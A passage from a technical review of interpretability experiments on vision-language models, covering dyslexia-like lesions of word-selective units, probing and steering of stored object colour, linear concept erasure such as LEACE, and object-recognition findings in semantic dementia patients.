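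The researchers also used puzzle scores to choose where to make the lesion. Removing word-selective units from the vision encoder's attention outputs, the adapter, or the language model's attention outputs lowered puzzle scores faster than reading scores. They chose the language model's MLP layers, where the units were most selective and where removing them harmed reading but not puzzle performance. This choice therefore partly explains the good puzzle score after the final lesion, but not the Kempler score.

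The repeats in two other models help here, if the researchers used the same type of layer. When intact, Molmo-72B answered 83% of the ROAR items correctly and PixTral-12B answered 86.75%. Removing their word-selective units significantly lowered reading accuracy but did not significantly change the score on the RAVEN puzzles. However, each repeat used only five localizer samples, and the puzzle test was no more sensitive than before.

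Comparing layers did produce something close to a double dissociation. Lesions in the language model's attention layers seemed to selectively impair performance on the puzzles, while the lesion in its MLP layers impaired reading. This is further evidence that the reading loss is not just due to one test being harder than the other.

### Turning the units down instead of off

Honarmand and colleagues also multiplied the selected units' activity by factors between −2 and 4. Only a factor of 0, which removes the units completely, reliably produced the selective deficit. Other factors either had little effect or made the model produce nonsense. At a factor of 3.25, the model's response to a picture of the word "find" was that the word was not there, followed by dates and strings of zeros.

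Turning the units down may have had so little effect, compared with turning them off, because halving the activity of every selected unit leaves the pattern across them the same, so later layers can still tell one word from another. This explanation would fit a lesion that works by removing information. The fit with dyslexia is less clear, because researchers have described the word area of dyslexic readers both as underactive and as small or absent.

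### A visual area and a language model

In EPFL (2026), a news report from the Swiss university where the team works, Honarmand said that a hypothesis about a human brain component "happened in exactly the same way in the model". The behaviour may be similar, but the location differs, because the human word area is part of visual cortex and the effective lesion was in the language model. The language model receives the image only after the vision encoder has processed it.

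The team also used the units' activity to predict brain responses to videos. Small sets of the most word-selective units predicted these responses better than random sets did, but the advantage disappeared once the sets exceeded about 1.25% of all units. The lesion experiment removed more than five times that many. The brain data therefore support comparing the brain with the small fraction of removed units that were most word-selective, but provide little evidence about the rest.

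Other models do have word-selective parts in their vision encoders. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* reports a region of 261 word-selective units in Topo-Omni's encoder, though their preference for words was weak. A search beyond the encoder also found selective regions in the language part. *Dyslexify* (2025) removed between 4.5% and 10.1% of the attention heads in several CLIP encoders. In the two smallest, this lowered accuracy on a word-recognition test from 56% to 25% and from 66% to 36%. Accuracy on photographs from 100 ImageNet categories fell by less than one point.

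The method may explain why the lesion to Qwen2-VL's encoder did not produce a selective reading deficit. Honarmand and colleagues removed units from the output of the attention layers, after the matrix that mixes the heads. Huang found in GPT-2 small that an ablation at that point removes a little of every head instead of all of one. The encoder could therefore contain heads for reading that this lesion would miss.

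Ghuman and colleagues describe a continuing debate among neuroscientists over whether the human visual word form area represents the visual forms of words or has a more general role on which reading depends. *Functional Specialization of the Visual Word Form Area During Word Reading* sets out an "interactive" account, in which the area combines visual input with knowledge of words and represents their spelling, sound and meaning. If that account is right, it is less strange to treat units in a language model as a counterpart to the area.

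### "Beaf" and "golve"

To find out what kind of reading had suffered, the team used test items from *Dyslexics Exhibit an Orthographic, Not a Phonological Deficit in Lexical Decision* (Luke, Brown and colleagues, 2024). Some pseudowords sound like a real word ("beaf" for "beef"), and others swap two letters of a real word ("golve" for "glove"). Trouble with the sound-alikes is supposed to indicate a phonological deficit (in processing sounds), and trouble with the swapped letters an orthographic deficit (in processing spelling).

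After the lesion, accuracy fell by 8% on the phonological items (p ≪ 0.01) but did not change significantly on the orthographic ones (p > 0.059). Honarmand and colleagues conclude that the deficit is phonological, in line with the dominant view of dyslexia. But 0.059 is very close to the usual cutoff of 0.05. A significant fall on one kind of item and a nearly significant fall on the other do not establish that the two falls differ, which would require testing the difference directly.

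The human data do not match this pattern well either. In Honarmand and colleagues' analysis, dyslexic readers did worse on both phonological items (by 9%) and orthographic items (by 6%). Luke and colleagues had found a clear deficit on swapped letters but no significant difference on sound-alike items, the reverse of the lesioned model's pattern. Honarmand and colleagues suggest that some participants may have had other disorders that the dataset does not record. This might explain the orthographic deficit, but not why Luke and colleagues found no phonological one.

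The items also differ visually. "Beaf" replaces a letter of "beef", while "golve" only reorders the letters of "glove". A lesion that made letters harder to tell apart could therefore impair performance more on "beaf", regardless of how it sounds. Testing pseudowords such as "belf", which is also one letter away from "beef" but sounds different, would separate the two explanations.

The label "phonological" may also be misleading because sounding out "beaf" gives the sound of a real word, so it cannot help anyone reject the string as a nonword. *Speed and accuracy of dyslexic versus typical word recognition* states that readers can reject such items only by using their stored knowledge of spellings. *A Principled Relation between Reading and Naming in Acquired and Developmental Anomia* tests this knowledge with pairs like "school" and "scool". On that view, a specific loss on "beaf" would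 suggest that the lesion had damaged stored spellings or access to them.

### Letter patterns or stored words

The localizer does not show whether the units carry stored words. A scrambled word keeps much of the original's ink and contrast but loses its form. The units had to prefer intact words to scrambled ones, so a unit that responded to any dark strokes on a pale background would have ranked low. This excludes the crudest low-level cues, but a unit that detects the letter "e" could still be selected. Agrawal and Dehaene (2024), in *Cracking the neural code for word recognition in convolutional neural networks*, trained image networks to read and selected units with a similar contrast. Most of these units responded to particular letters at particular positions in a word. A localizer for stored words would have to compare words with pseudowords.

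Lexical decision also does not settle whether a model uses stored knowledge of words or low-level cues. Agrawal and Dehaene cite a study in which baboons told words from pseudowords by their letters alone. A model could likewise do better than chance by detecting common letter combinations, and removing the units that detect them would lower its score even if it had never recognised a word.

Shown the pseudoword "creat", the lesioned model classified it as a real word and described it as a possible verb. It copied "hus" correctly too, but defined it as a husk, a type of edible corn. In these cases the model evidently read the letters and then misclassified the string. Other answers were blank, switched to Chinese characters or repeated "image of the image". These look like general damage to the model's output, but they still count as reading errors. Counting each kind of mistake would show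 how much of the 32% fall was a failure to read.

The Kempler result implies that the lesioned model kept the meanings of at least some common words when they were given as typed text. Choosing the right picture requires the meanings of "dog" and "girl", and the model's score rose after the lesion.

An experiment with fonts suggests that the visual form of the letters also matters. The lesioned model did significantly better with OpenDyslexic, a font designed for dyslexic readers, and with Comic Sans than with Arial, and worse with the ornate Papyrus. The intact model's accuracy hardly changed across fonts. If the lesion had only deleted stored spellings, the font should have made no difference. However, a damaged model may have less capacity to read an awkward font, whatever the lesion removed.

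Wang and Ma (2025), in *Textural or Textual*, studied whether vision-language models represent a word in a picture by its meaning or as a visual texture. They removed nothing from the models and instead used a dataset of synonyms, which look different but mean the same (like "sofa" and "couch"), and paronyms, which look alike but differ in meaning (like "desert" and "dessert"). A layer that represents meaning should treat synonyms as similar and paronyms as different, and a layer that represents appearance should do the reverse.

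Wang and Ma also measured each layer's intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent ways in which its activity varies. In the later layers this number falls and accuracy on meaning rises, but mostly because the layers get better at telling similar spellings apart. A layer can score well on meaning by separating "desert" from "dessert" using only the extra letter. Clear differences in meaning appeared only in the final block. When Wang and Ma retrained just that block, misleading text in pictures affected the model less.

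*Visible Yet Unreadable* (2025) also suggests that these models depend heavily on how text looks. In both scripts studied, the models it tested read clean text almost perfectly but failed almost completely on altered text that people could still read.

If an encoder passes on a word mostly as a pattern of letters, the language model has to determine whether those letters form a word. That could explain why the lesion worked in Qwen2-VL's language model. This is a conjecture, because Wang and Ma measured what different layers represent but did not test which layers lexical decision depends on. Three further tasks for the lesioned model could help test it.

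| Task | If it lost letter patterns | If it lost stored spellings | If it lost only the "real or pseudo" judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy out a word from a picture | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
| Judge whether a typed string is a real word | succeeds | fails | fails |
| Match a written word in a picture to a photograph | fails | fails | succeeds |

Language models receive text in chunks, and a pseudoword is often split into more chunks than a common word. In the typed task, the model might use that difference instead of its knowledge of spelling. The answers about "creat" and "hus" already show successful copying of those two items, which is evidence against a complete loss of letter patterns.

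## Testing stored object colour with grey and recoloured images

Colour is easy to separate from the object that has it. Burgert and colleagues found that both people and CLIP recognise objects about as well in grey pictures as in coloured ones. An experimenter can therefore remove the colour from a photograph of a banana and check whether "yellow" is still present somewhere in the model. An experimenter can also recolour the banana blue, so that the picture conflicts with stored knowledge. Few other attributes allow both tests. Removing an object's shape usually makes the object unrecognisable, and it is hard to remove texture without blurring the outline.

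### Reading "yellow" from a grey banana

For *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders*, Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026) collected up to five pictures of each of 708 kinds of object and gave each kind one of ten canonical colours. They took some of the labels from Wikidata, but kept only 50 Pokémon characters because so many of its single-coloured entries were Pokémon.

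The researchers turned every picture grey by replacing each pixel's three colour values with a single brightness value. Brightness can still indicate colour, because yellow things are usually lighter than purple ones. So they also applied histogram equalisation, which spreads each picture's brightness values evenly from black to white. After this step, a picture of a lemon is no lighter overall than a picture of an aubergine, though the lemon may still be lighter than the table it lies on.

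Chen and colleagues then trained a linear probe on each layer of five vision encoders. For each colour, the probe computes a weighted sum of the encoder's activity, and it picks the colour with the highest sum. They trained it on four fifths of the object classes and tested it on the rest, rotating until every class had been in the test set. When bananas are in the test set, the probe hasn't been trained on any bananas, so to answer "yellow" it has to use something in the encoder's activity that grey bananas share with grey lemons and daffodils. The most common colour is white, with 99 of the 708 classes, so a probe that always answered "white" would be right 13.98% of the time.

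On the equalised grey pictures, the best layer of each encoder gave between 40.2% and 43.8%. That is 33 to 40 points lower than on the coloured pictures but about three times the baseline. Picking the best layer flatters these figures slightly, though not by nearly enough to explain the gap. Two of the encoders, CLIP and SigLIP, had learned from captioned pictures. DINOv2, which had learned from pictures alone, did at least as well, so the encoder does not need captions to acquire this information. Larger versions of DINOv2 did better:

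| DINOv2 version | Parameters | Colour | Grey | Grey, equalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 22 million | 71.1% | 46.2% | 41.8% |
| Base | 86 million | 77.0% | 48.6% | 43.8% |
| Large | 304 million | 79.4% | 51.0% | 46.0% |
| Giant | 1.1 billion | 80.6% | 51.8% | 48.0% |

Equalisation lowered scores by 4 or 5 points at every size. The models may therefore have relied partly on brightness when they succeeded on plain grey pictures, but equalisation also makes pictures look less natural, which could have lowered the scores too.

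### What else could give the colour away

Chen and colleagues checked for leftover colour using Visual CounterFact, a dataset of ordinary pictures and recoloured copies from *Pixels Versus Priors* (Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues, 2025). They turned both versions grey and equalised them. A probe for the painted colour scored close to its baseline, while probes for the canonical colour scored well above theirs on both versions.

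A blue banana and a yellow one do not look the same in grey, so this test is harder than it may seem. With the usual weights for red, green and blue, pure yellow has a brightness of about 226 out of 255 and pure blue about 29. Equalisation evidently removed most of the colour information in these differences. But the check does not rule out texture as a cue. The painted colours were unrelated to the objects' materials, so a probe for them could not have used texture, even if texture is a good guide to canonical colour. The recoloured banana also kept the texture of its peel, so a probe that relied on that texture would have passed on both versions.

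Texture and material are good guides to colour, since leafy things are mostly green and many furry things are brown. Chen and colleagues accept that such cues remain and do not treat them as a flaw, because they claim only that canonical colour is readable through the encoder's representation of the object. To test that link, they trained a second probe to identify the object. In the later layers of four encoders, the colour probe's prediction matched the canonical colour of the object the second probe predicted in roughly 55% to 65% of cases, more often than it matched the colour of the true object. If the second probe misclassifies a grey lemon as a potato, for example, the colour probe apparently tends to predict brown.

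That is what one would expect if the encoder linked objects with their colours. However, both probes read the same activity, and a lemon that looks like a potato could mislead each of them separately. The fifth encoder, ViT-MAE, learned by filling in missing patches of pictures, and its activity was the least useful for naming objects. Yet the colour probe reached 40.3% on it, only 3.5 points less than on DINOv2. So part of the colour information does not seem to depend on knowing exactly what the object is.

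Weak colour vision does not explain ViT-MAE's result either. In *Beyond Color Geometry*, Igali and Shamoi (2026) compared how eleven encoders represent visible colour, and two encoders of ViT-MAE's type came closest to the graded way people sort colours. These two represented the background's colour about as well as the main object's, whereas probes on caption-trained encoders were 12 to 14 points more accurate on the object. An encoder can therefore represent visible colour very well without ranking first on canonical colour.

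A stricter test would use pairs that look similar apart from their colour. Lemons and limes have much the same peel and nearly the same shape, and polar bears and brown bears both have fur. If a probe could predict the canonical colour of each member of such pairs from grey pictures on plain backgrounds, texture would be a much less likely explanation.

Another line of work rebuilds pictures from a network's internal activity. *Modular feature inversion* does this for DETR, a network that finds objects in photographs. *Understanding Transformer-Based Vision Models via Modular Feature Inversion* (2024) reports that recoloured objects kept their false colours in pictures rebuilt from DETR's early activity. In pictures rebuilt from later stages, a green stop sign turned red and a grey giraffe turned yellow. The yellow cannot have come from the grey giraffe's pixels, but it may not have come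 from DETR either. A rebuilding network trained on ordinary photographs could supply an object's usual colour wherever DETR has discarded the colour in the image.

### What vision-language training changes

Chen and colleagues also probed three encoders before and after they became part of a vision-language model, and probed the image tokens inside the language model. The table gives the best layer's accuracy on equalised grey pictures.

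| Model and original encoder | Probe | Original encoder | Encoder after joint training | Inside the language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo (CLIP) | Colour | 43.9% | 36.8% | 42.7% |
| | Object | 65.0% | 26.2% | 59.7% |
| mPLUG-Owl (CLIP) | Colour | 43.0% | 30.8% | 40.6% |
| | Object | 64.4% | 7.0% | 57.5% |
| PaliGemma (SigLIP) | Colour | 43.3% | 42.9% | 43.2% |
| | Object | 73.3% | 71.5% | 69.9% |

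A low probe score is weak evidence that information is missing. Testing only the encoder would have suggested that mPLUG-Owl had lost nearly all its knowledge of objects. But the language model receives the image only through that encoder, so the information must have been there in a form that a linear probe could not recover. Most of it became recoverable again in the adapter, before the language model processed it.

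Recovered colour is harder to interpret than recovered object names, because a language model that recognises a banana can add "yellow" from its own stored knowledge. In Molmo, however, the colour score was back near CLIP's level in the language model's first layer, when the language model had done little processing that could have added the colour.

The models' answers matched the probe results poorly. When Chen and colleagues showed a grey picture and asked for the object's typical colour, Molmo was right for 44.5% of the objects, mPLUG-Owl for 25.6% and PaliGemma for 4.1%, although the probe had read the colour about equally well in all three. Very little of the information in PaliGemma's image tokens reached its answers to this question.

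They also asked what colour the object in the picture was. The models gave the right answer, "grey", only 15% to 23% of the time. This may reflect a general bias against answering "grey" rather than the use of stored knowledge about the object's colour. *Color in Visual-Language Models* (Arias, Baldrich and Vanrell, 2025) tested CLIP with simple shapes on plain backgrounds. When a white, grey or black shape lay on a coloured background and the text asked for the shape's colour, CLIP gave the background's colour 99.83% of the time. Counting how many of the wrong answers name the object's canonical colour would separate the two explanations.

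### This strawberry and most strawberries

Recoloured pictures avoid the problem with "grey", because the visible and stored colours both have ordinary colour names. Golovanevsky and colleagues started from objects with a strong typical colour. Some came from an earlier survey in which at least 30% of people had listed the colour as an attribute of the object, and others came from GPT-4o. They found a picture of each object on a white background and asked the model LLaVA-Next for its colour. They then chose a false colour at random from the five common colours that LLaVA-Next ranked least likely, avoiding close pairs such as red and orange. They isolated the object with a segmentation program and changed its hue but not its saturation or brightness, so a blue strawberry still has its seeds and shading. This gave 575 pairs. They also made 877 pairs for size, in one of which a fly appears larger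 than a strawberry.

Three vision-language models were asked either "What color is this strawberry?" or "What color are most strawberries?" For a blue strawberry, the right answer to the first question is "blue" and the right answer to the second is "red". The table shows accuracy on the colour questions.

| Model | "This", normal picture | "This", recoloured | "Most", normal picture | "Most", recoloured |
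|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Next | 82.1% | 81.7% | 84.2% | 37.9% |
| Qwen2-VL | 85.2% | 83.7% | 87.1% | 47.5% |
| Janus-Pro | 86.8% | 82.6% | 84.5% | 43.3% |

The models could have scored 84% to 87% for "most" with normal pictures by reading the colour off the picture, so these scores may not reflect stored knowledge of strawberries. Only the last column separates the two sources, because there the picture gives the wrong answer. The 38% to 48% of correct answers in that column must have come almost entirely from stored knowledge. This is a lower bound on what the models know, because a model may know that strawberries are red and still answer "blue". Asking the same question with a grey picture, or with none, would show how much they know when nothing contradicts that knowledge.

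Stored knowledge barely affected the answers about "this" strawberry. A larger effect would have made accuracy clearly higher when the picture matched that knowledge, but the difference was only 0.4 points in LLaVA-Next, 1.6 in Qwen2-VL and 4.2 in Janus-Pro.

These questions also name the object. The language model can get from "strawberries" to "red" without the image, so the correct answers do not show that the vision encoder stores colours. Chen and colleagues' prompts said only "this object", so the model had to recognise it first. Even CLIP's text encoder may hold such links. In *Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues*, Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026) had 162 CLIP-type models match 100 words to 480 plain colour patches. For foods and plants, the models chose the same idealised colours that people choose, although the test included no pictures of the objects.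 For abstract words, they often defaulted to blue.

Golovanevsky and colleagues used the logit lens to see which answer was ahead at each layer. When they showed LLaVA-Next a recoloured strawberry and asked what colour "most" strawberries are, the probability of the stored colour rose in the middle-to-late layers, but the colour shown overtook it near the end. They describe this as a competition that the picture usually wins. The leading answer changed at least once in 58% of such cases in LLaVA-Next, but in only 25% in Qwen2-VL and 11% in Janus-Pro, so the description fits LLaVA-Next much better than the other two models.

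### Steering between the picture and memory

Golovanevsky and colleagues next tried to control which source a model used. They ran each recoloured picture with both questions and recorded the activity $h$ at the last position of the prompt. The average difference at layer $l$ is a steering vector:

$$S^{l} = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\left(h^{l}_{i,\text{this}} - h^{l}_{i,\text{most}}\right)$$

Here $D$ is the number of picture-and-question pairs. Adding $S^{l}$ to the activity at several successive layers should push the model towards the picture, and subtracting it should do the same towards memory. The test used cases the model had originally got wrong, so the success rate without steering was zero.

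| Model | Colour, towards picture | Colour, towards memory | Size, towards picture | Size, towards memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Next | 89.9% | 57.2% | 66.9% | 27.6% |
| Qwen2-VL | 93.6% | 56.8% | 85.5% | 52.4% |
| Janus-Pro | 94.0% | 46.3% | 71.4% | 45.2% |
| Average | 92.5% | 53.4% | 74.6% | 41.7% |

A probe is a separate classifier, so its success shows only that the information can be read from the model's activity. Steering changes the model's own answer, so the activity it alters must influence behaviour. General disruption probably doesn't explain the change, since it would be unlikely to make a model name the right colour nine times out of ten.

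The vector probably contains little about any particular colour, because its two halves come from the same pictures and averaging over hundreds of objects cancels most of what is specific to strawberries. What remains is the difference between being asked about this object and being asked about most objects. The vector works like a switch between two sources, but does not show where either is. Steering towards memory worked only about half the time, but it still provides some evidence of stored knowledge, because a model that answers "red" to a blue strawberry must have got that answer from somewhere other than the strawberry's pixels.

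Steering also shows what the model can be made to do, which may differ from what it normally does. In LLaVA-Next, changing the colour question from "most" to "this" raised attention to the image tokens by at most 13.1%, while the steering vector meant to imitate that change raised it by up to 40%.

### Removing an attribute instead of a unit

To test whether a model needs its record of canonical colour, an experimenter has to remove that record. Ablating units is imprecise, because information about a colour may be spread over many units that also encode other things. Concept erasure instead removes directions, which are weighted combinations of units. It deletes only the part of the activity that lies along those directions.

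Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues introduced the behavioural version of this test in *Amnesic Probing* (2020), using BERT, a language model that fills in missing words. They trained a linear probe to read a property, removed the directions it used, and trained a new probe on what was left, repeating this until no probe beat the baseline. Then they measured how well BERT could still predict words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

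| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before | Word prediction, intact | Random directions removed | Property removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 264 | 92.3% | 94.1% | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.0% | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% | 94.1% | 12.3% | 7.1% |

BERT's activity clearly showed where phrases start, but removing this information did not hurt its performance. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy did not predict how much BERT depended on a property. This is the main reason to doubt that the roughly 40% Chen and colleagues read from grey pictures shows what the encoders use.

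The last row shows a weakness of the method. BERT's activity has 768 dimensions, so removing 738 directions leaves only 30, and removing random directions did nearly as much damage. As a second control for such cases, Elazar and colleagues gave the removed property back as an extra input and retrained the output layer. This fully restored accuracy for part of speech, but accuracy for grammatical relations reached only 73.8%, so the erasure must have removed other information too.

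*LEACE* (2023) reduces this collateral damage. It proves that no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess at a property exactly when every class has the same average activity. For colour, the average over yellow things would have to equal the average over red things, and so on for all ten colours. The smallest edit that achieves this is

$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W\,(x - \mathbb{E}[X])$$

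The matrix $W$ rescales the activity $x$ so that it varies equally in all directions. $P$ keeps only the directions in which the class averages differ, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. The formula then subtracts the result, which is the part of the activity that separates the averages. Erasing ten colours requires removing at most nine directions. For parts of speech in BERT, this method removed 17 directions, while twenty rounds of the older method removed 360.

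How important a property appears depends on the erasure method, much as it depends on the replacement value in an ordinary ablation. When *LEACE*'s procedure erased part-of-speech information at every layer of the language model LLaMA-7B, prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while random erasure left it at 0.69. An earlier erasure method raised it to 3.24. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) reran the BERT test and found that removing random directions did more damage than the original procedure in two out of three cases. This never happened with the two newer methods.

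LEACE removes only what a linear classifier can read. Suppose half of the yellow objects have a value of −2 along some direction, the other half have 2, and all other objects have 0. Both groups average 0, so LEACE changes nothing, but a later layer could still pick out the yellow objects by their distance from zero. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, warns that imperfect erasure of this kind confounds any conclusion about what the model uses.

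### Erasure in image encoders

The warning applies to image encoders. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) used LEACE on four of them, including CLIP, to erase attributes of faces in CelebA portraits. A linear probe's accuracy fell exactly to chance on the data used for the erasure, but a small neural network could still recover the attributes from new pictures. The paper also measured how well classifiers could read the erased attribute when they were given a second attribute of the person. Between 91.5% and 97.3% of that leakage remained after LEACE.

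That experiment measured what classifiers could decode after an erasure. No published experiment appears to have erased canonical colour from a vision model and then measured what the model could no longer do.

An object's canonical colour depends entirely on what the object is, so nobody can erase every trace of canonical colour and keep object recognition intact. If a model can still tell a banana from a strawberry, it has enough information to infer which one is yellow. Erasure can only remove the directions in which yellow things as a group differ from red things, and even this may damage recognition if the same directions help to tell fruits apart. An experimenter could partly protect object identity with the method from *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025), which erased smiling from portraits in which smiling and glasses nearly always went together,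 but kept the features that a linear classifier needs to detect glasses.

The layer at which visible colour is erased also matters. *Beyond the Doors of Perception* (2024) found that CLIP and DINOv2 hold an object's visible colour and its shape in separate sets of directions in early layers. Transplanting one object's colour into another object's tokens worked in those layers, but did no better than chance from the fifth layer on. Erasing visible colour from an object's tokens in a late layer could therefore come too late, as replacing the background did in Wang and Lu's experiments.

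### A combined colour experiment

The experimenter fits LEACE to an encoder's activity on equalised grey pictures, with canonical colours as labels. On coloured pictures, LEACE would mostly find visible colour. As in the probing study, the objects used for fitting should differ from those used for testing. Before looking at behaviour, the experimenter checks that new probes, including nonlinear ones, can no longer decode canonical colour and that an object probe still works. As a control, the experimenter removes nine random directions or, better, nine directions that carry another attribute, such as the object's material.

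The model then answers two questions about grey, normal and recoloured pictures: what colour such objects usually are, and what colour this one is. The questions should not name the object. The table shows how each hypothesis predicts accuracy will change relative to the control.

| What the erased directions carried | Usual colour, grey picture | Usual colour, normal picture | Usual colour, recoloured picture | Visible colour, normal or recoloured picture |
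|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored colour that the model uses | falls | falls slightly, since the picture shows the answer | falls, and more answers name the painted colour | no change |
| Visible colour | no change | falls slightly | rises, since the misleading colour is gone | falls |
| Texture or material that goes with a colour | falls | falls slightly | falls | no change |
| Nothing that these answers depend on | no change | no change | no change | no change |
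| Something that every answer needs | falls | falls | falls | falls |

The same directions could carry both seen and remembered yellow. Ablating them would then lower accuracy for the usual colour of grey objects and the visible colour of normal ones, but the model would still name the objects as well as before. Naming accuracy separates this result from the one in the last row, where it should fall too.

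Stored colour and texture predict the same results on all three kinds of picture, so the experiment also needs look-alikes such as lemons and limes. If the erased directions carried stored colours, erasing them should make the model confuse the fruits' usual colours when both are shown in grey. If they carried the texture of peel, which the two fruits share, erasing them should not affect how well the model tells those colours apart. Grey texforms would also help, because a colour probe that did well on them would be relying on texture or coarse form.

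If erasing colour from the encoder has no effect, two further tests would be needed. The language model may supply the colour once the encoder has identified the fruit, in which case erasing colour from the language model's activity should have an effect. Or later layers of the encoder may recompute the colour from the object's identity, which erasing colour at every layer would at least make harder.

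The test also needs a model that is accurate enough on objects shown in grey. PaliGemma's accuracy is already so low that it could hardly fall further, whereas Molmo was right about some 315 of the 708, which is enough to detect a moderate loss. It is better to leave out white, grey and black objects if the model tends to avoid those words.

To test sufficiency, the experimenter could average the model's activity for grey pictures of things that are usually yellow, subtract the average for things that are usually red, and add the difference to its activity for a grey strawberry. If the model then said that such fruits are usually yellow but still called it a strawberry, adding the difference would be enough to change the remembered colour without changing which object the model recognises.

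## Semantic dementia in patients and in network models

After ablation, a model might still recognise a lemon but have lost the knowledge that lemons are yellow. Neuropsychologists have long disagreed about whether people can recognise an object by its shape after forgetting what it is. Much of the evidence comes from semantic dementia, a disease in which the front of both temporal lobes wastes away and patients gradually lose their knowledge about objects. Researchers have also imitated the disease by damaging small neural networks. Those experiments matter for ablation tests because what a network lost depended on how they damaged it.

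### From the specific to the general

*Object recognition under semantic impairment* (Rogers, Hodges and colleagues, 2003) describes how patients with semantic dementia lose specific knowledge first. They can still tell animals from tools when they can no longer tell a pig from a goat, and they may call a pig a "dog". Their speech stays fluent and grammatical, apart from the missing words. Until late in the disease, they usually perform normally on tests of visual perception, such as recognising the same object photographed from different angles.

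Their drawings show the same loss. When patients draw an object ten seconds after seeing a picture of it, they leave out distinctive parts, such as a cow's horns and udder, and add typical ones, such as four legs on a seal. They copy the same pictures well while looking at them, and they reproduce abstract figures from memory fairly well. So neither poor vision nor a general loss of memory for pictures can explain the errors.

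### Camels without humps

In an object-decision test, a patient sees a drawing and says whether it shows a real object. The unreal objects are chimeras, which combine parts of real ones, such as a turtle's body with a snake's head and neck. Every part is familiar, so the patient has to know what the whole object looks like.

In the 1980s, Riddoch and Humphreys studied a patient, J.B., who could retrieve little information about objects by sight but scored in the normal range on object decision. J.B. also did fairly well on purely verbal tests of knowledge. The researchers argued that the brain stores object shapes, called structural descriptions, separately from its knowledge of what objects are, and that the connection between the two was damaged in J.B.

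Rogers and colleagues hold that recognition always draws on semantic knowledge, and they suspected that the drawings made the test too easy. If most of the real animals look typical and most of the chimeras look odd, a patient can do well by accepting whatever looks typical. Typical appearance would then be a shortcut, as a water background is for identifying waterbirds.

The test used 32 pairs of drawings, each showing a real animal and a chimera. In half of the pairs the real animal looked more typical, such as a donkey next to a donkey with a hump. In the other half the chimera looked more typical, such as a camel without a hump next to a real camel. Healthy volunteers were nearly perfect on both kinds. The 20 patients did much worse when the chimera looked more typical. One patient, P.D., chose correctly in 13 of the 16 pairs where the real animal looked more typical, but did worse than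 chance in the others.

Thirteen of the patients also took a standard object-decision test. For the more severely impaired half of this group, the 95% interval for average accuracy was 81% to 91% when the real animal looked typical, 56% to 69% on the standard test, and 42% to 67% when the chimera looked typical. Guessing gives 50% on each. The same patients could therefore seem to have nearly intact object recognition or none at all, depending on the pictures.

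Patients can use the same shortcut on the standard test. Rogers and colleagues picked out 44 of its drawings, half typical-looking and half odd, with equal numbers of real animals and chimeras in each half. Four severely impaired patients accepted nearly all the typical-looking animals as real, including the chimeras, and guessed on the odd ones. They scored no better than chance on these drawings, although they had scored above chance on the full test.

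Even a correct choice can come from a mistake. A patient called J.G. correctly chose a cow with an udder over one without, but said the animal must be male. She had apparently mistaken the udder for genitals, and she chose a horse with an udder for the same reason.

Object decision scores were also lower in patients with greater general loss of knowledge. The standard test correlated at 0.88 and 0.93 with two tests of meaning that used only words. A single system supporting both abilities would produce such high correlations, but so would two neighbouring systems that waste away together. A statistical comparison found no need for a second system, but with 20 patients it had little power to detect one. Rogers and colleagues call the comparison "only suggestive".

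### The case for a separate store of shapes

Typicality does not fully explain J.B.'s performance either. Severely impaired patients who relied on it scored 56% to 69% on the standard test, while J.B. scored in the normal range. *Declining object recognition performance in Semantic Dementia* (Tree and Playfoot, 2015), which argues for a separate store of shapes, describes other patients of this kind. One, called SB, judged only 55% of simple statements about foods correctly, such as "Onions grow on trees", when guessing would give 50%. She could still tell drawings of real foods from food-like chimeras with 96% accuracy.

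Tree and Playfoot followed two patients with semantic dementia, JD and NJ, for several years. They tested semantic knowledge by asking the patients to match a picture, such as a pyramid, to the more closely related of two others, such as a palm tree and a pine tree. For object decision, they used 60 pairs of drawings like those of Rogers and colleagues, grouped by whether the object was familiar and by which drawing looked more typical. The table shows some of their results for the harder pairs only.

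| Patient and session | Matching by meaning | Familiar object, chimera more typical | Unfamiliar object, chimera more typical |
|---|---|---|---|
| JD, 2008 | 96% | 93% | 93% |
| JD, 2011 | 69% | 93% | 93% |
| JD, 2012 | 62% | 93% | 80% |
| NJ, late 2007 | 73% | 100% | 100% |
| NJ, late 2008 | 69% | 73% | 93% |
| NJ, early 2009 | 58% | 80% | 93% |
| NJ, late 2009 | 58% | 80% | 73% |
| Healthy volunteers | 98% | 98% | 98% |

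Tree and Playfoot stress that when JD and NJ had equal semantic scores (69% on the matching test), JD did better on object decision, scoring 93% on familiar objects to NJ's 73%. They report this difference as highly significant (p < 0.001), but their test value is what results from treating the percentages as counts out of 100. Each condition seems to have had only 15 pairs, so JD would have got 14 right and NJ 11. Fisher's exact test on those numbers gives p ≈ 0.33, so the difference could easily be chance.

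How well JD did at the end is better evidence. By 2012, JD's score on the matching test was not far above the 50% that guessing would give, yet JD still picked the real object in 80% to 93% of the harder pairs. P.D. and another of Rogers and colleagues' patients, A.T., had scored only slightly lower on the matching test and had done worse than guessing on atypical animals. The two sets of drawings differed, so the comparison is rough. But something other than a preference for typical things must have guided JD's choices. (Both JD and NJ said that they felt they were guessing.)

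Tree and Playfoot can also explain why patients err towards the typical without involving semantic knowledge. If a drawing matches no stored shape exactly, a patient may accept it because it resembles many of them, as a camel without a hump resembles many animals. Damage to the store of shapes would then produce the same errors.

Zannino and colleagues proposed that people can use either route but normally rely on meaning. If so, object decision should get worse as semantic knowledge fails and then recover once the knowledge is too damaged to use. JD and NJ showed no such recovery, though they may not have reached that stage.

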